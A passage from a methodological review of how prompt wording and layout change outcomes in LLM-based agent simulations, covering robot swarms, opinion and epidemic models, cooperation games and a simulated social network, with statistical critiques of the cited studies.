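A second layer of code prevents collisions by checking the moves that the models propose. When two robots are about to get too close, it requests another move from the less urgent one. Li and Zhou tested this with ten robots forming a circle, in ten trials per model.

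| Model | Trials with a collision, instructions only | Trials with a collision, code check added |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 | 0 |
| Claude 4.5 | 4 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6 | 0 |

The prompt already asked the robots to keep a safe distance, so they failed to follow a clear rule, and better wording might not have fixed the problem. The improvement is large, although 30 trials without a collision are still compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 10%.

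Code can correct only the mistakes that someone has anticipated. In another run, a robot steered by Qwen-Max was 2.88 units from its goal but kept moving the maximum of 6 units, so it repeatedly overshot. The model had calculated the distance correctly but did not use it to set the length of the move. One line of code limiting each move to the remaining distance would have fixed this.

### What remains for the model to decide

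Each such line makes the group more reliable and leaves less for the model to do. The model controlling the GPT-4o ants also had less to do once code took over comparing scents and making random turns. *LLM-Powered Swarms* recommends going further by having a model choose the strategy and conventional algorithms handle fast, low-level control.

In LLM-Flock, little of the final pattern needs a language model. Ten robots spaced 10 units apart belong on a circle with a radius of

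$$\frac{10}{2\sin(180^\circ/10)} \approx 16.2$$

and a short program can calculate their positions exactly. GPT-5 matched the accuracy of a conventional method, but each step could take more than ten seconds. The circle is also not a collective pattern in the sense of an ant trail, because every robot's prompt names it.

The foraging robots draw one another to rich areas by sharing locations, which no prompt describes. But the code determines when a robot shares a location and how fast that location fades. The model's choices replace only two of the controller's seven numbers, the λ for returning to a site and the probability of giving up. The documentation recommends keeping all other settings the same when comparing the two controllers. If Li and colleagues did so, the "training-free" robots still used five numbers from the genetic algorithm.

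Robots running on code alone can also collect a good deal. In Hecker and Moses's large simulations with mixed pile sizes, memory and shared locations raised the yield by an average of 46%, so swarms without either collected about two-thirds as much as the full version. This limits the damage a badly worded prompt can do, which helps anyone who needs working robots, but it makes the effects of wording on a group harder to study, because a steady yield may simply mean that the prompt controls very little. Having the robots pick at random from the same lists would show how much of the yield depends on the model's choices.

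## Opinions and epidemics: when a synonym changes the result

None of the swarm experiments compared two wordings with the same meaning in the same simulation, but two studies that simulated people came closer. Ju and colleagues reworded one question in a simulation of political opinions, and the share of opinions with the wrong sign rose from 12% to 44%. Williams and Hosseinichimeh (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity of Generative Agents*, replaced "knows about" with "is aware of" in a simulated epidemic and found no significant change. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies changed different parts of the prompt and measured different things.

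### How far the agents stray from the formula

Ju and colleagues started from an opinion model in which each agent averages the views close to its own. Their 20 agents held opinions on the free market and the planned economy, scored from −1 to 1, and ignored any agent whose score differed from their own by more than 0.9. For the language model, they widened the scale to −5 to 5 and gave each whole number a phrase, such as "moderately in favor of". They used Llama 2 and Llama 3, which Meta released in 2023 and 2024, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

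Write *f* for the formula, *h* for the language-model version and $x_t$ for everyone's opinions at step *t*. Both versions take $x_t$ and produce the opinions for the next step. The *inconsistency* of the language-model version is its average error *L* over all *T* steps:

$$C(f,h)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\big[L(f(x_t),\,h(x_t))\big]$$

Here 𝔼 means the average over the opinions that the formula produces at that step. Ju and colleagues measured the error in two ways: as the distance between the two opinions on the stretched scale, and as the percentage of opinions with the wrong sign. The *sensitivity* to a rewording is the change in inconsistency that it causes:

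$$S=\big|\,C(f,h_{\text{original}})-C(f,h_{\text{reworded}})\,\big|$$

The researchers argue that a simulation with high sensitivity can't explain much, because two nearly equal descriptions of the agents lead to different outcomes.

A low *S*, however, doesn't guarantee that two prompts produce the same behaviour. Suppose the formula puts every agent at 0, one prompt puts them all at 1 and another puts them all at −1. Both prompts have an inconsistency of 1, so *S* is 0, although the agents disagree completely. *S* also ignores whether a rewording makes things better or worse. When Ju and colleagues removed line breaks and apostrophes from a prompt, Llama 3's average distance from the formula fell from 2.1 to 1.2. That is a sensitivity of 0.9, but the agents had become more accurate. (The researchers removed both at once, so nobody knows how much of the effect came from the line breaks.)

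### The reworded question

The table gives the percentage of Llama 2's opinions that had the wrong sign in networks with more or fewer connected pairs of agents.

| Chance that two agents are connected | Original question | Reworded question | Differently structured question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15.7% | 26.3% | 58.0% |
| 50% | 15.5% | 18.4% | 55.8% |
| 90% | 9.2% | 23.2% | 48.4% |
| 100% | 11.8% | 44.0% | 49.3% |

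The restructured question added about 40 points to the error on every network. The effect of the rewording ranged from 3 to 32 points, and the well-known figure of 44% comes from the network where it was largest. The margins of error on that network are plus or minus 9 points for the original question, 23 for the reworded one and 33 for the restructured one. The paper describes some of its results as worse than a random agent's, but its figures give random agents an error of 65.7%.

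The prompts in the paper's appendix show that a yes/no question became a forced choice, which is a bigger change than "reworded" suggests. The topic is the same, but many people would also answer those two questions differently.

Under the original question, a "wrong sign" error usually involved a neutral opinion rather than an agent switching sides. The measure has three categories (positive, negative and neutral), so an agent that is slightly in favour when the formula makes it neutral also counts as wrong. When Ju and colleagues left out neutral answers, the original question's error fell to 1.7%.

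Neutral answers were likely to be common. With a cut-off as wide as 0.9 and everyone connected, the formula soon brings the agents together near the average of their starting opinions. For 20 opinions drawn evenly from −1 to 1, that average typically lies about

$$5\times\frac{1/\sqrt{3}}{\sqrt{20}}\approx 0.6$$

from zero on the stretched scale. Anything within 0.5 of zero rounds to neutral. The correct answer is therefore often neutral or only just outside it, and an error of a single point is enough to change the category. In such a run all the agents are near the same threshold, so many of them can be right or wrong together. That may be one reason why the margins are so wide. The average distance from the formula rose much less dramatically, from 1.2 to 1.7.

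### Reading an opinion and holding one

Ju and colleagues changed the question used to convert an agent's finished text back into a number, but left alone the prompt that tells an agent how to respond to its neighbours. Part of the effect is therefore a change in measurement. Suppose an agent writes that markets usually work but that some planning is necessary. A language model asked whether this agent supports the free market might answer yes, but might answer differently about the same text if it had to choose between two systems.

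A separate test suggests that this step was unreliable. The researchers converted numbers to text and back, with no social influence in between, and the results got worse near zero. They could have found out how much of the 32-point rise came from measurement by saving one set of texts and asking both questions about each text.

At every step, Ju and colleagues replaced the language model's opinions with the formula's, so errors could not accumulate. Without these resets, a misread opinion would affect later steps as well as the measurement, because it determines what the agent posts next and which neighbours are close enough to influence it. In the earlier example, a wording that raises every opinion by 0.02 per step would produce an error of 0.4 after twenty steps, but this test would show an error of only 0.02 at each step.

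Resetting could also make a prompt look worse than it is. If the agents' errors are independent, averaging 20 opinions at the next step cancels most of the error. The 44% figure is the error rate for single steps, and the experiment did not show whether the group would have drifted away from the formula.

### A town that reads the news

Williams and Hosseinichimeh ran a simulation using the model from *Epidemic Modeling with Generative Agents* (Williams, Hosseinichimeh and colleagues, 2023), in which an invented virus, Catasat, spreads through an invented town, Dewberry Hollow. Each day, every agent gets a prompt with its name, age, personality traits and symptoms, and the percentage of the town that fell ill the day before. The language model's answer determines whether the agent stays at home. An agent that goes out meets five others, and each meeting between an infected and a susceptible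 agent has a 10% chance of passing on the virus. The illness lasts six days, so if everyone goes out, the first patients infect about 5 × 0.1 × 6 = 3 people each.

The 2023 paper used gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, an early version of the model behind ChatGPT. The prompt study, posted in August 2026, identifies its model only as "ChatGPT". But it gives the cost of a run as of June 2023, so it probably used the same version, and its results are best read as evidence about a model from 2023.

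The town had 100 agents, two of them infected at the start, and each version ran five times for up to 50 days. Three versions changed the prompt's text and two changed only the names:

- "is aware of" replaced "knows about" in the sentence about the virus;
- "learns" replaced "knows" in the same sentence;
- the line saying that the agent goes to work to support itself now opened with "Even though", followed by the fact that the agent had enough savings, and ended by saying that it goes to work for the money;
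- all the agents had women's names, where the baseline had 50 men's and 50 women's;
- half the agents were called Jose and the other half Maria.

To compare each version with the baseline, the researchers fitted a regression to the daily figures:

$$m=\beta_0+\beta_1c+\beta_2c^2+\beta_3E+\beta_4\,cE$$

Here *m* is the share of agents who go out, *c* is the share of the town newly ill the day before, and *E* is 1 for the changed version and 0 for the baseline. A negative β₃ means that fewer agents go out at any level of illness. β₄ shows whether the gap grows as cases rise. For "learns", the fitted equation is

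$$m=0.92-25.8c+192.9c^2-0.07E-1.80\,cE$$

The next table gives β₃ from the regression without the last term, and then the share of agents that the full equation predicts will go out when 2% of the town is newly ill.

| Change | β₃ alone | Significant? | Baseline | Changed version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "is aware of" | −0.015 | no | 50% | 48% |
| "learns" | −0.10 | yes | 48% | 38% |
| Savings | +0.09 | yes | 52% | 60% |
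| Women's names only | 0.00 | no | 51% | 51% |
| Jose and Maria | −0.02 | no | 49% | 47% |

(The baseline varies slightly because each row comes from a separate regression.)

### Why "learns" and the savings line made a difference

Williams and Hosseinichimeh expected "learns" to make the agents more cautious, since it suggests that the virus is news to them. The simulation may strengthen this effect, because every prompt repeats the same sentence and the model remembers nothing from the day before, so an agent that "learns about" the virus does so again every day of the epidemic. Swapping "learns" and "knows" is a content change because the two words state different facts.

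The researchers expected the savings line to keep more agents at home, because they could afford to stay there, but more of them went out. The line mainly weakened the agents' response to new cases. It raises the share going out by 2 points when there are no new cases and by 14 points when 4% of the town is newly ill. In the full regression, nearly all of the difference comes from β₄, the interaction between the savings line and new cases, which is 3.04.

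Williams and Hosseinichimeh suggest that the model assumed people who work without needing the money must enjoy the work. The grammar of the sentence supports this, because "even though" introduces a reason for staying at home and, in the rest of the sentence, the agent goes to work anyway. A prompt that kept the original line and added only "[agent's name] has enough savings" would have tested the effect of money without describing someone who disregards it.

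### No significant difference is not proof of no difference

According to the abstract, synonymous prompts cause "negligible changes to the model's outcomes". The regression shows only that any effect of "is aware of" was too small to distinguish from the variation in the data. To show that the two phrases are equivalent, the researchers would have had to decide how large a difference matters, say 5 percentage points, and show that the whole confidence interval lies within that margin.

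The paper doesn't give standard errors, but they can be estimated roughly from its results. The coefficient of −0.10 for "learns" has three stars, which presumably means a p-value below 0.001, so its standard error is no more than about 0.03. The coefficient of −0.015 for "is aware of" is not significant, so its standard error is at least about 0.008. If that standard error is also no larger than the one for "learns", the 95% interval extends between 1.5 and 6 points on either side of the estimate. With the smallest standard error, the synonym's effect lies between −3 and 0 points, which most modellers would call negligible. With the largest, it lies between −7.5 and 4.5 points, so the true effect could be most of the size of the effect of "learns".

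Even the wider interval may be too narrow. The regression for "is aware of" has 383 data points, but they are days from only ten epidemics. The 100 agents keep their personalities throughout a run, so a town that by chance has many cautious people will be cautious every day. The same problem made the differences between ant colonies look more certain than they were. The problem also affects the significant results, although a shift of 10 points is much harder to attribute to chance. The researchers published their data, so anyone could repeat the analysis with each run, rather than each day, as the unit.

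The result for names shows why this matters. The 2023 paper analysed nearly 68,000 decisions from a town of 1,000 agents and found that an agent's gender had a highly significant effect. The coefficient was −0.84, which means that one gender's odds of staying at home were

$$e^{-0.84}\approx 0.43$$

times the other's, with personality and age held constant. The baseline prompt printed in the later paper doesn't state a gender, so if the earlier prompt was the same in this respect, the model must have inferred it from the name. The later experiment was a weak test of this. Half the baseline agents already had women's names, so renaming the others could reveal only half of any difference between men and women, and the Jose and Maria version didn't change the balance at all. The effect may have been specific to the larger town, or five runs may have been too few to detect it. Either way, the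 lack of a significant result is a poor reason to conclude that names don't matter.

### An epidemic can absorb part of the change

Rewording a prompt can also affect the group's behaviour less than the individual's, because the agents in this model respond to the consequences of their own caution. If they stay at home more, fewer people fall ill, the news improves and they go out again.

*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) estimated the strength of this feedback by putting the original prompt to a DeepSeek model, collecting 462 decisions and fitting a curve to them. As with GPT-3.5, caution rose with the number of cases and then levelled off. In a simpler epidemic model, agents who followed this curve cut the peak to a seventh of what it was without feedback and made the epidemic last roughly twice as long.

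The regression equation for "learns" can illustrate what such feedback does to a change of wording. Case numbers stop rising when each patient infects, on average, one other person. How many people must stay at home for that to happen depends on the virus and not on the prompt. Suppose it happens when 48% of the town goes out. With "knows", the agents reach this level when 2% of the town is newly ill each day, and with "learns" they reach it at 1.5%. At that point both towns are equally active. Someone comparing only how many people go out would conclude that the wording had no effect, although one town has a quarter fewer new cases. (The illustration ignores the growing number of people who are immune.)

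Williams and Hosseinichimeh avoided this problem by comparing the two prompts at the same level of illness. But they did not report how many agents fell ill under each prompt, or how high the peaks were. The only hint is the number of data points, which suggests that epidemics with the savings line were on average 13 days shorter than those with "learns", if all the regressions share the same baseline runs and count each day once.

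*Epidemic Modeling with Generative Agents* (2026), a Virginia Tech dissertation on the same model and with the same title as the 2023 paper, states that synonyms and names left the course of the epidemic "statistically unchanged". The same caution applies to this claim. The dissertation also compared 21 configurations of language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In most of them, a given personality trait changed agents' likelihood of staying at home in the same direction, but the size of the effect differed several-fold. Newer or larger models did not cluster at any particular level of caution. A synonym that is harmless in GPT-3.5 may therefore change the result in another model.

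Other simulations give further reason for doubt. In *Generative agent-based modeling*, from the same research group, Ghaffarzadegan, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) simulated how a norm spreads through an organisation. The outcome depended on the wording and order of the prompt, according to *AI Agents as Policymakers in Simulated Epidemics* (2026). In *An Infectious Disease Spread Simulation Based on Large Language Model Decision Making*, Khaokaew, Xue and colleagues (2026) used four open models to decide whether people with flu symptoms report them. They warn that minor changes in wording or context can shift the answers substantially.

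Their design at least lets a modeller measure such shifts with little computation. The models answer in advance for 96 profiles, one for each combination of age group, race, gender, education and income, and the simulated people draw from these stored answers. A modeller could reword the question, collect the 96 sets of answers again and see which ones changed before simulating an epidemic.

### The same people under two wordings

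Mao, Gandhi and Gutfraind (2026), in *Toward Evidence-Informed LLM Selection for Generative Agent-Based Models*, made this kind of comparison using newer models. Their 224 profiles describe people in Chicago who inject drugs, a group at high risk of hepatitis C. Each model described each person's behaviour twice, once as if they had stable housing and once as if they were homeless. The difference between the two answers is the model's estimate of how homelessness affects that person's behaviour. The researchers then repeated the procedure with a paraphrased prompt and checked whether each difference kept the same sign (positive, negative or zero).

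The paraphrase left the direction unchanged in 93% of cases for DeepSeek v3.2, 83% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 57% for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. The figures for individual behaviours ranged from 32% to 100%. The table shows four of the nine behaviours.

| Behaviour | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek v3.2 | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injecting in public | 100% | 75% | 99% |
| Using another person's syringe | 70% | 95% | 40% |
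| Number of injections | 97% | 99.6% | 34% |
| Non-fatal overdoses | 49% | 100% | 32% |

The lowest figures are about what chance would produce. If the three directions were equally common and the two prompts' answers were unrelated, the answers would agree a third of the time.

A model can get a high figure, and so look robust, either because it produces a strong effect or because it gives everyone the same answer. Claude's agreement on public injecting reflects a strong effect, since homelessness raised the share of injections in public by 56 percentage points on average. DeepSeek gave every person zero overdoses under the original prompt, housed or homeless, so its score for overdoses was perfect as long as the difference stayed at zero under the paraphrase.

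The test can also exaggerate the effect of wording, because it treats zero as a separate direction. A difference that moves from 0 to 0.01 injections a week counts as a disagreement, just like one that moves from −5 to 5. Although Mao and colleagues set the temperature to 0, they did not measure how often repeated runs of the original prompt would have disagreed with each other.

The models answered more consistently when the researchers asked directly whether, for example, homelessness is associated with more overdoses. Claude and DeepSeek each gave the same kind of answer to both wordings for 31 of 32 relationships, and GPT-OSS did so for 28. A modeller who tests a model only with direct questions like these could therefore miss that its descriptions of individuals change with the wording.

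### Why the studies disagree

The studies changed different amounts of wording in different parts of the prompt. Mao and colleagues paraphrased a prompt with instructions for many behaviours, and Ju and colleagues changed the question the model had to answer. Williams and Hosseinichimeh replaced two words in a background sentence with "is aware of" and kept the question, the case numbers and the description of the virus the same. They acknowledge that they tried only one pair of very close synonyms, and that more distant ones could still change behaviour.

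How changes are counted matters at least as much. The epidemic study measures the share of the town that goes out. If a rewording makes ten agents go out who would have stayed home, and ten others stay home who would have gone out, that share doesn't change, but Mao and colleagues' method would count all twenty as changes. Similarly, in their data, GPT-OSS under the paraphrased prompt had 19 people acquire hepatitis C only if they were homeless and another 19 only if they were housed, so the average effect of homelessness was zero even though it changed the outcome for 38 people.

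The right method depends on the simulation. In Dewberry Hollow, agents meet regardless of who they are, so it makes little difference which ten stay at home. Among people who share syringes, the virus spreads along particular connections, so it matters a great deal who takes the risks. Mao and colleagues did not put their answers into such a simulation, so the effect on the spread of hepatitis C is unknown. Interactions between agents can amplify a change as well as dampen it.

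A researcher could make both kinds of count cheaply with the epidemic model, using the same check on saved prompts that would suit the ants and the foraging robots. One baseline run produces up to 5,000 prompts, and a complete run cost about two dollars in June 2023. The researcher could replace "knows about" with "is aware of" in each saved prompt, then count how many answers switch from staying at home to going out and how many switch the other way.

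## Cooperation games and a simulated social network: when interaction enlarges a change

In the epidemic model, the agents' own caution limited the effect of rewording. In the cooperation game that Ye and colleagues reported in October 2026, interaction enlarged the effect of a changed prompt for three of the four models in the comparison that their paper highlights. Across all their comparisons, however, interaction shrank the effect more often than it enlarged it.

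### The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

In each round of this game, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The table gives a player's points.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Player defects | 5 | 1 |

A player scores more in any single round by defecting, whatever the other player does. But two players who cooperate for ten rounds get 30 points each, while two who always defect get 10 each. Players have a reason to cooperate when the game repeats, because each can punish a defection in later rounds.

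Ye and colleagues tested four models released in 2025, running 30 ten-round games per condition. The prompt contained a persona (a description of the character the agent should play), the payoffs and the history of the game. The model returned an action followed by a short reason, so the reason couldn't help it choose, unlike the rationale in the bird prompt, which came before the answer.

### One persona in three layouts

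The researchers wrote the persona as plain prose, as a bullet list (which they call "descriptive") and as a table. The table contains the same four commands as the list, with a label for each.

| Plain prose | Bullet list and table | Label in the table |
|---|---|---|
| "You are a strategic participant focused on maximizing your long-term payoff." | "Maximize your long-term payoff" | Goal |
| "Study opponent behavior for exploitable patterns," | "Study opponent for exploitable patterns" | Observation focus |
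| "and adjust your strategy to gain advantage" | "Adjust strategy to gain advantage" | Strategy |
| "while staying competitive." | "Stay strategic and competitive" | Style |

The list and the table differ almost only in presentation. The plain version differs a little more from the list, because it describes a character instead of giving orders and mentions competitiveness only at the end of a sentence instead of in a separate command. Most people would probably play the same way under all three.

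Two GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 98.2% of the time with the plain persona, 23.0% with the bullet list, and 97.0% with the table. The extra command to be competitive can't explain the drop by itself, since the table includes it too (unless the label "Style" makes it seem less important).

The next table gives the change in cooperation between two agents, in percentage points.

| Change of persona | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
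|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain to list | −75.2 | −77.7 | −35.7 | −1.3 |
| Plain to table | −1.2 (not significant) | −14.3 | −36.0 | −7.7 |
| List to table | +74.0 | +63.3 | −0.3 (not significant) | −6.3 (not significant) |

Across models, the largest effect ranged from 7.7 to 77.7 points. GPT-5.2 responded to the table much as it did to the prose, while Gemini responded to it as it did to the list.

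Changing the description of the game mattered less. One version called the two options cooperating fairly and exploiting the other person, and another called cooperation the safer choice and defection the riskier one. The largest difference between versions was 19.3 points for GPT-5.2 and under 10 for the other models. These two versions change the content of the description. The first adds a moral judgement, and the second is arguably false, because a defector always gets at least one point and a cooperator may get none. Writing the game's history as a table or a story, with or without summary statistics, significantly affected only GPT-5.2, by at most 6.2 points.

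In an unplanned comparison within the GPT-5.2 results, cooperation seems to differ by at least 17 points between two ordinary ways of explaining the rules. The moral description raised cooperation by 19.3 points over the standard one, so cooperation under the standard description was at most 80.7%. With the neutral description used in the persona test, the same plain persona cooperated 98.2% of the time. As printed, the standard description adds an instruction to maximise total points, which may account for some of the difference.

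### Measuring what interaction adds

Each model also played against four fixed programs. One always cooperates, one always defects, one chooses at random, and Tit-for-Tat cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Write $\Delta_o$ for the change in the cooperation rate against program *o* when the persona changes, and $\Delta_{\text{LLM}}$ for the change between two model agents. The interaction gap is

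$$A = |\Delta_{\text{LLM}}| - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{o}|\Delta_o|$$

A positive gap means that the persona change had a larger effect between two agents than against the programs. For GPT-5.2 and the change from prose to list,

$$A = 0.752 - 0.271 = 0.481$$

with a 95% interval from 0.327 to 0.622. The gap was 0.462 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.287 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For DeepSeek it was 0.013 − 0.101 = −0.088. The list changed DeepSeek's play by about 10 points against the programs and by hardly anything against a copy of itself.

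Mutual retaliation could produce a gap as large as GPT-5.2's. Suppose an agent always defects once the other player has defected, and a rewording raises its rate of unprovoked defection from 1% of rounds to 10%.

| Opponent | Cooperation before | Cooperation after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that always cooperates | 99% | 90% | 9 points |
| Program that always defects | 9.9% | 9% | 0.9 points |
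| Second agent with the same prompt | 91% | 45% | 46 points |

The cooperative program never retaliates, so each defection against it affects only one round. When two agents that never forgive a defection play each other, the first defection by either ends cooperation for the rest of the game.

The published payoffs can be used to check whether defections came in pairs. When a round of mutual cooperation turns into one where only one agent defects, the cooperation rate for that round falls by 0.5 and the average payoff also falls by 0.5. When both defect, the cooperation rate falls by 1 and the average payoff by 2. The change in the share of rounds with mutual defection is therefore the change in cooperation minus the change in average payoff:

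$$-0.752 - (-1.478) = 0.726$$

With the list, the share of rounds in which both GPT-5.2 agents defected was about 73 percentage points higher than with the prose, while the share with a single defector rose by only 5 points. By the same calculation, mutual defection between DeepSeek agents did not increase, although they defected alone a few more times.

This fits retaliation but doesn't prove it, because two copies of a model given the same prompt may both defect from the first round onward. The first-round choices would distinguish the two explanations.

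A small increase in an agent's defection rate would stay small if its partner forgave defections instead of retaliating. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) includes a reply in which Claude Opus 4.6 cooperates even though its opponent has just defected twice.

### Interaction can also hide an effect

The same model's gap can vary with the wording change. When GPT-5.2's persona changed from prose to a table, cooperation moved by an average of 58.9 points against the programs and by 1.2 points between two agents, a gap of −0.578. Claude Haiku 4.5 also had a negative gap for this change, −0.286, while Gemini's was positive.

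Ye and colleagues report the gap for 12 pairs of prompts in each of the four models, covering persona, game description and history. Interaction enlarged the effect in 9 of the 48 cases, shrank it in 15 and made no detectable difference in 24. Many of the reductions are small, and the cases overlap because each version appears in several pairs. Still, testing prompts only between two agents would have missed the largest change in how GPT-5.2 played against the programs.

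In an earlier paper from May, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-5.2 scored 2.00 more points per round with the table than with the prose when it played against the program that always cooperates. This is the full difference between steady cooperation (3 points) and steady exploitation (5), so the agent that cooperated with its copy 97% of the time exploited this partner in practically every round.

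Fear of retaliation may explain the contrast, but differences in the prompts may too. An agent playing a program is told that its opponent follows a fixed, unknown policy. An agent playing another agent is told that the other player is a model with the same prompt framing. If it expects that model to choose as it does, it has a reason to cooperate, since each would then likely get 3 points for cooperating but only 1 for defecting. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) shows that such information can matter. It gave models a score for how similar their opponent was, and they generally switched to full cooperation at a score between 60% and 80%. GPT-4o instead mixed its choices at every level.

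The two settings also differ in that only one player's persona changes when an agent plays a program, while both change when two agents play each other. The interaction gap therefore combines the effect of the agents responding to each other with the effects of a second changed prompt and a different description of the opponent. An experiment that paired an agent given the list with one given the prose, and described every opponent in the same words, would separate these effects.

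### Who answers whom on a social network

In Ye and colleagues' second simulation, 100 agents discuss whether governments should regulate advanced AI more strongly. Each agent has a fixed stance from −2 (strongly opposed) to 2 (strongly in favour). In each of 15 rounds, active agents see recent posts from their neighbours in the network and can post, repost, reply or stay silent.

Here the persona was written as either a bullet list or prose. The list gave the stance as a number with a key, while the prose stated it in words, so the model didn't have to interpret a number. Version 5 of the ants' prompt made a similar change.

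To measure clustering, the researchers compared *w*, the share of replies and reposts that stay within a stance group, with *e*, the share expected if agents ignored stance and each group stayed as active and as popular as it was:

$$r = \frac{w-e}{1-e}$$

If 55% of interactions stay within a group and 40% would do so by chance, *r* is 0.25. A value of 0 means stance makes no difference. The table compares prose with the list.

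| | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent chose the same type of action | 99.7% | 93.6% | 85.0% | 66.3% |
| Agent answered the same author | 55.1% | 59.3% | 61.0% | 14.4% |
| Change in targeting of other groups | +5.2 points | −0.9 points | +2.3 points | −7.4 points |
| Change in within-group share (*w*) | −5.1 points | +1.0 points | −2.3 points | +7.2 points |
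| Change in clustering (*r*) | −0.194 | −0.002 (not significant) | −0.035 | −0.023 (not significant) |

When given prose instructions, GPT-5.2's agents took the same kinds of actions but interacted more often with agents they disagreed with. In the May paper, Ye and colleagues reported clustering of about 0.25 for this model in the standard network. If the baseline clustering was similar here, the prose instructions removed most of it.

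The figures for answering the same author are harder to interpret. The agents' posts differ from run to run, so later agents see different feeds and may answer someone else even if the persona hasn't changed. Comparing two runs with the same persona would show how much disagreement to expect. The measure also counts a pair of decisions as a disagreement when neither agent answered anyone.

The third and fourth rows nearly mirror each other, because an interaction that doesn't go to another group stays within the agent's own. The change in the network's within-group share is therefore mostly the change in individual choices, added up. It is no larger than the change in those choices, so it isn't evidence of amplification. Ye and colleagues likewise caution that they haven't established a causal path from the choices to the network. Their agents also can't change their minds, which removes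 one way a small difference could have grown.

DeepSeek's agents stayed within their own groups more often, but clustering didn't change significantly. This can happen if one group becomes more active or attracts more replies, because *e* then rises along with *w*.

### A checklist for simulations

Ye and colleagues turned these lessons into a checklist called TRAILS, the Taxonomy for Robustness Audits in LLM Simulations. It lists five kinds of presentation choice, such as layout and the order of instructions, and eight kinds of design choice, such as the model and the network. Researchers first state their claim and how much variation it can tolerate. They then vary the choices that might matter and decide how far the claim holds.

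The team applied this to its own GPT-5.2 results. It judged the claim of stable cooperation "implementation-sensitive", meaning that it depends on a choice with no counterpart in the situation being modelled. The team judged the claim that the network forms echo chambers "inconclusive", because it had set no threshold for what counts as an echo chamber.

Sorting the choices takes judgement. TRAILS treats replacing "Left" with "Democrat" in a persona as a change of presentation, although the two words differ in meaning. One audit is also not enough to establish which choices matter. In May, showing GPT-5.2's agents ten posts instead of five significantly raised clustering, by 0.030, while making agents active more often had no significant effect. In October, the longer feed raised clustering by only 0.001, but more frequent activity significantly raised it, by 0.068.

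### What counted as a change in 23 of 27 tests

In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (August 2026), Bin Tareaf varied prompts and settings much more widely, using twelve open models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. He reported that at least one change significantly altered behaviour in 23 of 27 combinations of model and game.

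That figure alone is weak evidence about the effect of wording, because the changes included a selfish persona, a moral description of the game, a larger group and a shorter memory. Bin Tareaf separates these changes from those that present the same information differently.

| Kind of change | Examples | Significant effects |
|---|---|---|
| Content or design | Persona's motives, framing, reasoning instruction, temperature, group size | 56 of 111 comparisons |
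| Presentation | Persona as list or table, history as a story, order of actions, names instead of letters | 8 of 71 comparisons |

Only eight presentation changes had a significant effect, so they affected at most eight of the 27 combinations. These proportions are probably too high, because Bin Tareaf excluded comparisons in which every run gave the same result under both versions. But ten runs per changed version may have been too few to detect small effects. None of the presentation changes paraphrased an instruction.

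A few effects were very large. Listing the two actions in the opposite order cut cooperation by 58 points in Qwen3-14B and by 40 in Llama 3.1. Order also mattered in a game where 24 agents meet in pairs and try to settle on a shared name. All agents saw the same list of ten names, and in five models they agreed on the first name on it from the first meeting. The shared order helped them coordinate. When each agent got the names in its own random order, these groups still reached agreement, but needed 75 to 129 meetings instead of 50, the minimum the test could detect.

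Average cooperation in human experiments lies between 20% and 50%, and none of the twelve models fell in that range. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) also found that all five small open models it tested differed from the human cooperation rate. In a game where players contribute to a shared pool, eight of eleven models matched human contributions in the first round, but none did in the last. Matching people's first moves is therefore little evidence that agents will respond to each other as people do.

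Larger models also vary. Affonso tested 25 models on the same set of games, and their cooperation rates in the Prisoner's Dilemma ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Changing the model can change the outcome as much as changing the persona's layout.

### Asking an agent to think first

An instruction to reason step by step before answering produced one of the largest effects in Bin Tareaf's benchmark. Qwen3-8B normally cooperated in every round, but its cooperation fell by 99 percentage points with this instruction. The model's built-in thinking mode was off throughout. Bin Tareaf rightly counts the instruction as a design change, since it alters how the agent reaches a decision and not just how the prompt describes the game.

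One possible reason is that the simplest analysis of a single round favours defection. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) found a similar drop in cooperation in a shared-pool game with only one round, where nobody can retaliate. A model cooperated in 96% of 100 trials when it answered directly and in 33% when it first worked through 15 reasoning steps. In a repeated game, two agents that both defect because of this reasoning each get 1 point per round, instead of the 3 they would get by cooperating.

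Models trained to reason also cooperated less in the shared-pool games of *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025). That comparison is weaker evidence about reasoning itself because such models also differ from others in their training data, size and safety training, as *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) points out. Affonso made a closer comparison, between two versions of one model, and found little difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time, and its thinking version 26.5%.

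Leaving reasoning out doesn't guarantee steady cooperation either. *The Memory Curse* (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B without explicit reasoning and varied how much history it saw. In one game, its cooperation rate fell from 99% at a history length of 1 to 25% at a length of 80. At a length of 40 it averaged 31%, with a standard deviation of 28 points across three runs, so a single run with the same prompt could have looked fairly cooperative or almost entirely selfish.

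## One behavioural rule in twenty-six wordings

Most of the experiments so far compared a prompt with only a few alternatives. Ye and colleagues tried three layouts of one persona in their two-player game. With so few versions, a result may depend on the particular sentences the researchers wrote. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method called RePair, which samples wordings as a pollster samples voters. Its main test used 26 versions of each of five behavioural rules. One rule had the predicted effect in every version, while another had no clear effect in either direction.

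### Sampling sentences as well as runs

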